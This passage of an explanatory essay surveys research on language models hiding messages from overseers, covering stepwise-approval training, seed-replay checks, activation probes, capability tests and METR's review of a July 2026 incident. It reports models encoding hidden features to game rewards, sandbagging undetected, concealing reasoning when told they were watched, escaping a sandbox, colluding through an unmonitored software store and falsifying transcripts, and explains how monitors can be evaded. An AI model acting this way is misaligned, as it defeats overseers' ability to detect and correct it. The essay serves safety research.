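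The experiment came out as predicted, and the overseer never had to detect the code. Farquhar and colleagues trained five models with each method, using the same overseer and the same rewards. Both kinds of model learned to avoid almost all penalties. The models trained in the ordinary way scored higher than should have been possible without using nationality, while those trained with stepwise approval reached roughly the best score possible without it. The researchers then changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary models did much worse on the altered applications, and the others did about as well as before, so only the ordinary models had been using nationality to make their decisions.

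The result depends on how the overseer judges a summary. In another version, Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval by giving the summary to a frozen copy of the model and scoring the copy's decision. The model soon resumed encoding nationality in the tone of its summaries, because a gloomy summary led the frozen copy to reject the application. They also warn against less obvious versions of this mistake. If the overseer asked a prediction market how well a summary would work, traders might notice the hidden nationality and forecast a high reward, and the overseer would then reward the code without knowing it existed.

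Training on an overseer's approval of each step is bound to lose some performance, since the model can't learn a strategy whose value the overseer doesn't see. Farquhar and colleagues mention an AlphaGo move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Training on approval would probably have missed it. But giving up some reward can also improve the results. In a programming task where the model wrote tests and then code to pass them, ordinary training produced trivial tests and high scores. Stepwise approval produced lower scores but better programs, as judged by tests the model had not written.

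Farquhar and colleagues advised against using the method on the systems of January 2025. They thought developers could still detect and correct misbehaviour in those systems. But they concluded that a developer who trains a model with an overseer's penalty and full credit for later results must be willing to tolerate encoded reasoning.

A more basic limitation is that the method acts only between steps, while training still rewards everything within a step together. If a model writes its whole chain of thought and its answer in one response, that response is a single step, and a code inside it can earn reward as before. A developer could divide the reasoning into shorter passages and have an overseer approve each one, but the overseer would then be grading the reasoning, which OpenAI's guidelines rule out. OpenAI's policy lets the results of the reasoning count towards the reward but excludes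 the overseer's grade of it, whereas dividing the reasoning this way rewards each passage for the overseer's approval and excludes later results. A developer who carelessly combined the two, by rewarding reasoning for both the overseer's grade and later results, would bring back the original problem.

Stepwise approval suits collusion better, because a message between two agents is a natural step to evaluate. The developer would reward the sender for how useful its message looks, not for the receiver's success. However, the agents then couldn't learn to cooperate from the results of working together, and such learning is often the reason for training them jointly.

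### Leaving the sender fewer words to choose from

A language model can usually continue a text in many plausible ways. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) traces the hidden channel to this freedom. Part of the freedom comes from chance, and a developer can remove that part without making the text less varied.

The computer writes "can" 75% of the time and "is able to" otherwise by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and choosing "can" if the number is below 0.75. The numbers come from a seed, a short starting value that determines the whole sequence. If the developer records the seed, a second computer can repeat the calculation later. If the draw was 0.31, the text should contain "can", and if it contains "is able to" instead, something other than chance determined the wording.

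If arithmetic were perfectly repeatable, an overseer could rerun the model with the same random draws, and every token would have only one valid value. The random choices could then carry no message. In practice, computers round their numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, which can change with the hardware or with the number of requests the machine handles at once. For example, the first computer might put the boundary between two tokens at 0.7500, while the overseer's computer puts it at 0.7501. If the random draw was 0.75005, the two computers choose different tokens, and the overseer has to accept either one.

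This leaves a small amount of freedom. Suppose 99% of tokens have one valid choice and 1% have two. A text of 1,000 tokens then contains ten free choices, which allow at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different texts, so it can carry at most 10 hidden bits. Roger and Greenblatt's figure of 783 bits for an answer of about 1,270 characters is equivalent to roughly 2,500 bits per 1,000 tokens, at about four characters per token, so the check would cut the maximum by a factor of about 250. A sender with 100,000 tokens to fill would still have up to 1,000 bits.

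Numerical noise can also make honest text fail the overseer's check. If one honest token in 1,000 falls outside the range that the overseer accepts, 63% of honest texts of 1,000 tokens will contain at least one mismatch, so the overseer can't treat every mismatch as an attack. But allowing even one mismatch lets a sender hide more data. A sender who can replace any one token in a 1,000-token text with anything from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 50 million options, enough to encode nearly 26 bits. That could be more than all ten ambiguous tokens carry together. A sensible overseer would allow a mismatch only where the written token was a close runner-up, so the amount of hidden data would again depend on the number of near-ties.

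The overseer also has to choose the seed. A sender that could pick it might try about 1,000 seeds, keep the text that happened to encode the right 10 bits and report that text's seed truthfully, so the text would pass the check. Each further bit would double the work, so this method is slow for longer messages, but short signals like "buy" or "sell" would take almost no computation.

Repeating the calculation takes less computer time than writing the text did, because the second computer already has all the tokens and can process them together. The developer can also check only a sample. If altered texts reliably fail the check, a random sample of 5% would catch at least one of 100 altered texts more than 99% of the time. The developer does have to store the prompt, the seed and the exact version of the model for each text, and has to control a trustworthy copy of the model, so it can't check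 another company's agents this way.

The method's main weakness is that it accepts whatever the model would normally produce as valid. The second computer runs the same model on the same prompt, so it also reproduces any code the model learned in training. A model that has learned to describe English applicants gloomily will do so again in the repeated calculation, and the summary will match. The 10-bit limit applies only to what someone can add by interfering with the random choices, not to information that the model's normal output already carries.

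The check is therefore strong where detectors are weakest, and the reverse. A recorded seed exposes even the perfectly secure schemes described earlier, because they use message bits in place of the random draws. This would matter if an intruder took over the server or if an agent could alter the software that runs it. The letter substitutions that Skaf and colleagues' model learned, which any attentive reader might have questioned, would pass every time. (If someone had secretly replaced the approved model with a retrained one, a check against the approved weights would reveal the swap.)

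Recorded seeds can still help find learned codes indirectly. A developer can run the model twice with the same seed, changing only the secret in its instructions from "buy" to "sell". If the two texts are identical, the receiver can learn nothing about the secret from that text. If they differ, the secret caused the difference, though the difference may be harmless.

To limit how much information learned codes can carry as well, a developer would have to restrict what the model may write. For example, if two agents exchange a form with three boxes and four permitted entries in each, the form carries at most 6 bits, whatever the model has learned. The legitimate content has to fit into the same 6 bits, so this suits routine messages between agents but not a chain of thought.

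### Reading activations instead of text

As a network processes a text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier used to predict something from these numbers, such as which secret the model has seen. It can succeed even if the text reveals nothing about the secret.

Westphal and colleagues tested probes on a threat from outside the developer's own training. In their scenario, an attacker fine-tunes a model to take secrets from its prompt and hide them in ordinary-looking answers, and an institution that handles sensitive data unknowingly runs the model. The institution can inspect the model but doesn't have the key to the code. The researchers prove that a large amount of hidden data can fit within the normal range of changes from fine-tuning, so comparing the model's writing with the original model's is little help.

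Probes reading the later layers recovered the secret with up to 33% higher accuracy in models trained to hide it than in the corresponding base models. The difference persisted when the code was designed so that nobody without the key could recover the secret from the text.

The comparison with the base model is essential because both models process the prompt, so the secret is likely to leave some trace in the activations of either. A plausible explanation for the difference is that the later layers prepare the next word, and a model whose word choice depends on the secret needs the secret in those layers. If that is right, a cleverer code would not remove the trace, because the model would still have to use the secret when it writes.

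A probe can mislead for the same reason. A model trained to adapt its advice to a client's age also needs the age when it chooses its words, even if it adapts the advice openly. A stronger trace is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of a hidden message. The overseer also has to know what to look for. Westphal and colleagues knew the secrets, and an overseer could plant its own, but a probe for planted passwords may miss a code about something else. Westphal and colleagues' models, like those in *Now You (Still) See Me*, had also learned a regular code through deliberate training. A patchy code that emerged from reinforcement learning might not leave as clear a trace.

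Running probes on a large scale seems affordable. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system at OpenAI in which classifiers check the activations at every token the model writes and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the whole system adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. The investigators are necessary because running so many checks produces false alarms.

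OpenAI also replayed the records of the July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the break-in. This is some evidence that the system works in practice, though OpenAI ran the test itself on an incident it already knew about. Because the incident involved forbidden actions, the test is not evidence that the system's probes can find hidden messages.

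Like the check with recorded seeds, probes can't cover another company's agents, because they require access to the model itself.

### When the probe becomes a training target

A developer with a good probe could train the model by penalising it whenever the probe responds. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) discusses this kind of training for probes that detect deception. It risks teaching models to disguise their deception from the probe, although others have proposed it as a way to make models honest.

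A model trained against a linear probe could evade it by changing only how it represents the secret internally, while keeping the same code in the text. This wouldn't help it evade a text detector. A linear probe adds up the activations with fixed weights, so it responds to one particular pattern. If training moves the secret to a different pattern that later layers can still use, the probe no longer detects it, but the receiver gets the same message.

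Elazar and Goldberg's experiment with tweets was a small version of training against a probe, because their adversary read a network's activations rather than its text. A developer who has trained against a probe can't rely on its readings, just as Elazar and Goldberg couldn't rely on their adversary's, and should train new probes on the finished model.

The safer policy is to treat probes as OpenAI's guidelines treat the chain of thought, and let them raise alarms without affecting the reward. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. A pause doesn't change the model's weights, but what the developers do next might, in effect, select for evasion. If they discard every training run in which the probe responds and keep the first one in which it doesn't, they may have found a model that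 hides nothing, or just one whose hidden messages this probe can't detect. This pressure is much weaker than in training, since choosing among eight runs is a single three-bit choice, while training adjusts the model thousands of times. But a developer who restarts often should keep at least one probe that plays no part in those decisions.

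## Is there evidence of hidden messages in today's frontier models?

A model that can hide a message on request may never do so on its own. Researchers therefore have to ask separately whether a frontier model, one of the most capable available, can hide messages, whether it tends to, and whether it has done so in ordinary use. Ability is the easiest to measure, because a researcher can ask the model to hide something and count how often it succeeds.

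### Hiding a sequence of numbers

Karpov asked 34 models from six families, including Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, to hide a sequence of numbers in the answer to an everyday question, such as whether to drink coffee before or after breakfast. The prompt supplied the numbers and the code, a kind of acrostic that used one sentence per digit. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, acted as the overseer and read each question and answer without any hint about the code.

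Many of the models got almost nothing right at any length. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did best on short sequences:

| Digits to hide | Numbers encoded correctly | Whole sequence correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92% | 54% |
| 8 | 79% | 54% |
| 16 | 29% | 0% |
| 26 | 19% | 0% |

When the sequences contained only single-digit numbers, Opus 4.5 encoded every eight-digit sequence perfectly. But the numbers in each sequence were evenly spaced, so a rising sequence of eight single digits could only run from 0 to 7, 1 to 8 or 2 to 9. A receiver who knew this rule would learn at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, from eight sentences. The model can evidently keep a code going for eight sentences while answering a question sensibly, but that doesn't mean it could pass on an eight-digit password.

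The overseer missed most of these messages. It flagged fewer than 12% of the encoded answers from the three frontier models that Karpov examined more closely, and about 1% of Opus 4.5's single-digit sequences.

The scores also depend on whether a model attempts the task. The newer GPT-5 models scored lower than GPT-4.1 but also refused more often. In 6 of 644 trials, GPT-5.2 refused and then encoded part of the sequence anyway, so a refusal is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability. Average accuracy rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4 to 55% for Claude Opus 4.5.

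### Solving a problem in secret

Karpov then had five models solve a problem in the same kind of code while they answered an unrelated question. He adjusted the difficulty for each model and kept only problems the model could solve when it reasoned visibly but not when it answered immediately.

An attempt counted as a success only if the hidden answer was correct and the overseer detected nothing. The model also had to fail the same problem both when it answered immediately and when it first wrote 400 full stops, which allow more computation but can't record intermediate steps. Across 18 combinations of model and problem type, the success rate never exceeded 11%, and in most it was zero. Some models ignored the instruction and reasoned openly, while others produced text that looked encoded but contained no message. When models got a fair number of hidden answers right, the overseer usually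 caught them.

These problems were a poor test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 could reason in a code, because it could solve most of them internally and so had little use for one. On 128 of the 150 problems (50 of each of three types), it succeeded with full stops and failed with the code, and the reverse never happened. It therefore solved at most 22 in code but at least 128 without any readable reasoning, even though Karpov had selected problems that it got wrong when it answered at once. The two methods were closer for GPT-5.4-mini, which solved 11 problems only with the code and 14 only with full stops.

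Earlier studies had similar results. Karpov cites Zolkowski and colleagues' *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (2025) as evidence that models can pass hidden messages when asked, but also against steganographic reasoning, which the study tested with a maze. Anwar and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that models can reason in simple encodings when told to, but get worse as the task becomes more complex. Both descriptions can be true if models can reason only in very simple codes. Guo and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on 28 ciphers and, according to Karpov, found that the models could reason accurately only in trivial ones.

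All these studies relied mainly on prompts, so they can't rule out an ability that training would bring out. Karpov's reasoning tests also used only acrostics. GPT-5.5's success with hidden steps in the packing task showed that the choice of visible task can matter a great deal.

### A maths problem inside a coding task

OpenAI ran a more realistic test on GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, and on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the models had to complete a software task while also solving a maths problem and hiding the numerical answer in their code. OpenAI chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, so that it would have to write its reasoning somewhere.

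Sol could usually solve some problems when they were its only task, but it failed almost completely when it had another task as well. Astra solved them alongside another task, but an overseer that read both its reasoning and its actions caught it every time. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't reason steganographically.

The overseer was looking specifically for mathematics unrelated to the software task. The result is therefore fairly strong evidence that Astra didn't disguise its steps well, because even a slight trace of mathematics would have exposed them if the overseer recognised it. The result is less informative about a general-purpose overseer, which would not be looking for a particular kind of side task.

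Hiding a known message was again much easier. In ShadeArena, a test that combines an ordinary job with a forbidden side task, both models hid confidential financial figures in a conference summary. Sol used acrostics, captions and image metadata. Astra usually put the figures in encoded comments that stood out, so an overseer that saw only the models' actions caught it more often. OpenAI says Astra was caught more often because it was worse at hiding the figures, and that it intended to hide them just as much as Sol did. A developer who looked only at the detection rate might have wrongly concluded that Astra's behaviour had improved.

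### Concealment without a code

A model's tendency to hide information is harder to measure, because asking it to hide something already tells it what to do. In one experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy computer system. An overseer that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack. OpenAI then told Astra that such an overseer was reading its reasoning, but didn't ask it to hide anything. Astra wrote far less, and the overseer caught substantially fewer attacks. In some successful attacks, Astra wrote no reasoning. An overseer that also saw Astra's actions still caught every successful attack.

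This is evidence of a tendency to conceal, but Astra concealed its reasoning by leaving it out, not by encoding it. Astra could conceal more when OpenAI directly told it to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge without getting caught. An overseer that checked the reasoning for deliberate mistakes detected fewer than 11% of Astra's, compared with nearly all of Sol's.

Astra can also control what it writes while it reasons. OpenAI gave models instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. When the chain of thought was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%. In one example, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly.

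That passage looks like steganography because it is about one subject and the answer is about another, but the model probably did not need it to reach the answer. The question asked for a historical fact, which the model could probably recall without writing anything down, and nothing suggests that the answer depended on the desk or the mug.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used competition maths problems to measure how much Astra can do without written reasoning. It estimated that Astra solves half of the problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, while Sol solves half of those that take 3.6 minutes. AISI warns that the figure for Astra may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data.

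OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra's monitorability, meaning how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour, "has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol". OpenAI has seen no evidence of steganographic reasoning, and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is somewhat reassuring about long, complicated plans. But if AISI's estimate is roughly right, the range of tasks that need no written reasoning has grown considerably in one generation, so a model could become harder to oversee without learning steganography.

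### Possible causes

Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models, and OpenAI has not established why. It is fairly confident that training put no significant direct grading pressure on the chain of thought. The cause could still have been the indirect pressure described in the last section, in which grades for the answer also change the reasoning.

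OpenAI is also quite confident that changes to the architecture are not responsible. Astra uses looped transformers, which pass their internal results through the same layers more than once. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) they feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. They were not necessarily alarmed because it made Astra itself harder to monitor.

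In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to its *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) to clarify that it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought. The technical error that exposed reasoning to the reward function affected the next models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, among others. A company's stated practice is therefore weak evidence unless someone also checks the training software.

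### Paraphrase, retrain and compare

Tests of ability can't show whether a model has learned a code in ordinary training. Fabien Roger, co-author of the 2023 study on paraphrasing, designed a test for this and described it in Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025). The test looks for codes in the text's form, such as a choice between bullet points and numbers that the model uses later in its reasoning.

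Roger took 10,000 correct solutions to maths problems, with their reasoning, from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He had an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrase them in a standard style. He then fine-tuned one copy of the base model (the network before reinforcement learning) on the original reasoning and another on the paraphrases. If the originals had contained a useful code that paraphrasing destroyed, the second copy should have done worse.

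Paraphrasing the model's reasoning while it works would be simpler, but any drop in accuracy might then be due only to the interruptions. In an exploratory run, just asking the model to divide its reasoning into blocks lowered its accuracy by 7%.

The two copies performed almost equally well, so Roger concludes that encoded reasoning played no significant role in the model's performance on these problems. Copies that Roger trained to write no reasoning, or to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, did poorly, which supports the conclusion that the meaning of the reasoning mattered. Using weaker base models made little difference to the comparison. The copies did somewhat worse when the paraphraser rewrote the text in separate chunks, especially small ones, but the style of those paraphrases was also less consistent.

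Roger tested each copy on 1,500 answers. Chance alone can produce a difference of about three percentage points in samples of that size, so the test could easily miss a code that improved accuracy by only one or two points.

Anwar and colleagues object that other factors can create a gap or conceal one. The table illustrates their argument with invented numbers.

| Situation | Accuracy of the original model | Copy trained on originals | Copy trained on paraphrases | Conclusion from the gap |
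|---|---|---|---|---|
| No code | 80% | 75% | 75% | No code (correct) |
| A code that paraphrasing destroys | 80% | 75% | 65% | A code (correct) |
| A code that survives paraphrasing | 80% | 75% | 75% | No code (wrong) |
| A code that the base model fails to learn | 80% | 65% | 65% | No code (wrong) |
| No code, but paraphrasing drops honest steps | 80% | 75% | 65% | A code (wrong) |

Roger found almost no gap, so a false alarm of the kind in the bottom row isn't a concern for his result. His test could still have missed a code, because a code in the content can survive paraphrasing, as in the loan summaries. Roger recognised this problem and told the paraphraser to standardise the text, which makes a missed code less likely but doesn't rule it out.

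If the base model had failed to learn a code, both copies should have performed much worse than the original model, as in the fourth row. But a shortfall alone would be weak evidence, because a model may learn less from 10,000 examples than from a full run of reinforcement learning.

The choice of problems also limits what the result can establish. Hiding its work gives a model little advantage on an ordinary maths problem, so the model tested may not have been using a code. The test would be more informative on tasks where hiding something would benefit a model, such as those where an overseer had penalised its reasoning.

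In April 2026, Anwar and colleagues wrote that Anthropic was the only frontier developer to have publicly reported evaluations meant to rule out encoded reasoning, and cited one of Anthropic's 2026 system cards. OpenAI's test with hidden maths problems came later. It measures what a model can do on request rather than what it has learned to do unprompted, so it doesn't replace Roger's test.

### Strange wording

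The visible reasoning of frontier models has become less like ordinary human reasoning. In 2025, Roger wrote that every model's reasoning so far looked very close to ordinary human reasoning, apart from occasional changes of language. Anwar and colleagues cite two studies from the same year, by Schoen and colleagues and by Jose, that found non-standard language in the reasoning of frontier models. AISI found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than its predecessors, with more phrases whose meaning is unclear. People can still generally follow its reasoning, but AISI has preliminary evidence that it becomes less legible late in long tasks.

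Odd wording is not sufficient evidence of a hidden message. One chain of thought from Sol, which had to alternate between capital and small letters, contains the clumsy but clear phrase "We need need comply". AISI expects that some of Astra's obscure phrases would make sense to someone who knew the context, for example because they refer to categories in OpenAI's rules.

Hidden messages also don't require odd wording. To the overseer, Opus 4.5's acrostics looked like normal answers, so a search for strange passages would have missed them and flagged a lot of harmless shorthand instead.

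A developer can test whether a model's answers depend on a strange phrase by replacing it with a plain equivalent. If the answers get worse, the phrase may belong to a code, or it may be an abbreviation that the developer misunderstood. An overseer that can't read an abbreviation has much the same problem as one that can't read a code, so legibility is worth measuring even in models that hide nothing.

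### Seventy thousand messages between agents

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the largest known case of frontier models communicating without permission. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied the records. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

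The agents were taking a hacking test, and many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. While looking for a way to cheat, they discovered that they all used the same software store. They could leave messages for one another by creating folders in it.

The agents communicated through a route that nobody was watching instead of hiding messages in text that an overseer read, so this was not in itself steganography. In one message that METR quotes, an agent tells another that its task seems impossible and asks for details of its research. The message is a long string of capitals and underscores, full of technical names, but a person can read it without a key. METR mentions no encoded messages in its summary of its findings.

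The agents developed some jargon. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen an answer obtained by cheating, because they thought this would disqualify it. A newcomer would need the term explained, as with any workplace slang, but the agents weren't using it to hide anything. They also wrote openly about the message board in their chains of thought, where one wrote, "We've found other agents!"

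They did try to deceive an overseer in another way, by falsifying their transcripts. The agents wrongly believed that the scoring program would read the transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to alter them and learned to make it appear that they had run one command when they had run another. METR found such falsifications, all small in scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. This is direct evidence that agents will try to mislead an overseer, but they did it by changing the record of their actions, which an overseer could expose by comparing the transcript with an independent log.

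METR's investigation can't rule out that some of the messages also contained hidden ones. Its data didn't include all the communication, and the volume was so large that METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. A hidden message that looked like routine technical shorthand would have been especially hard to find this way.
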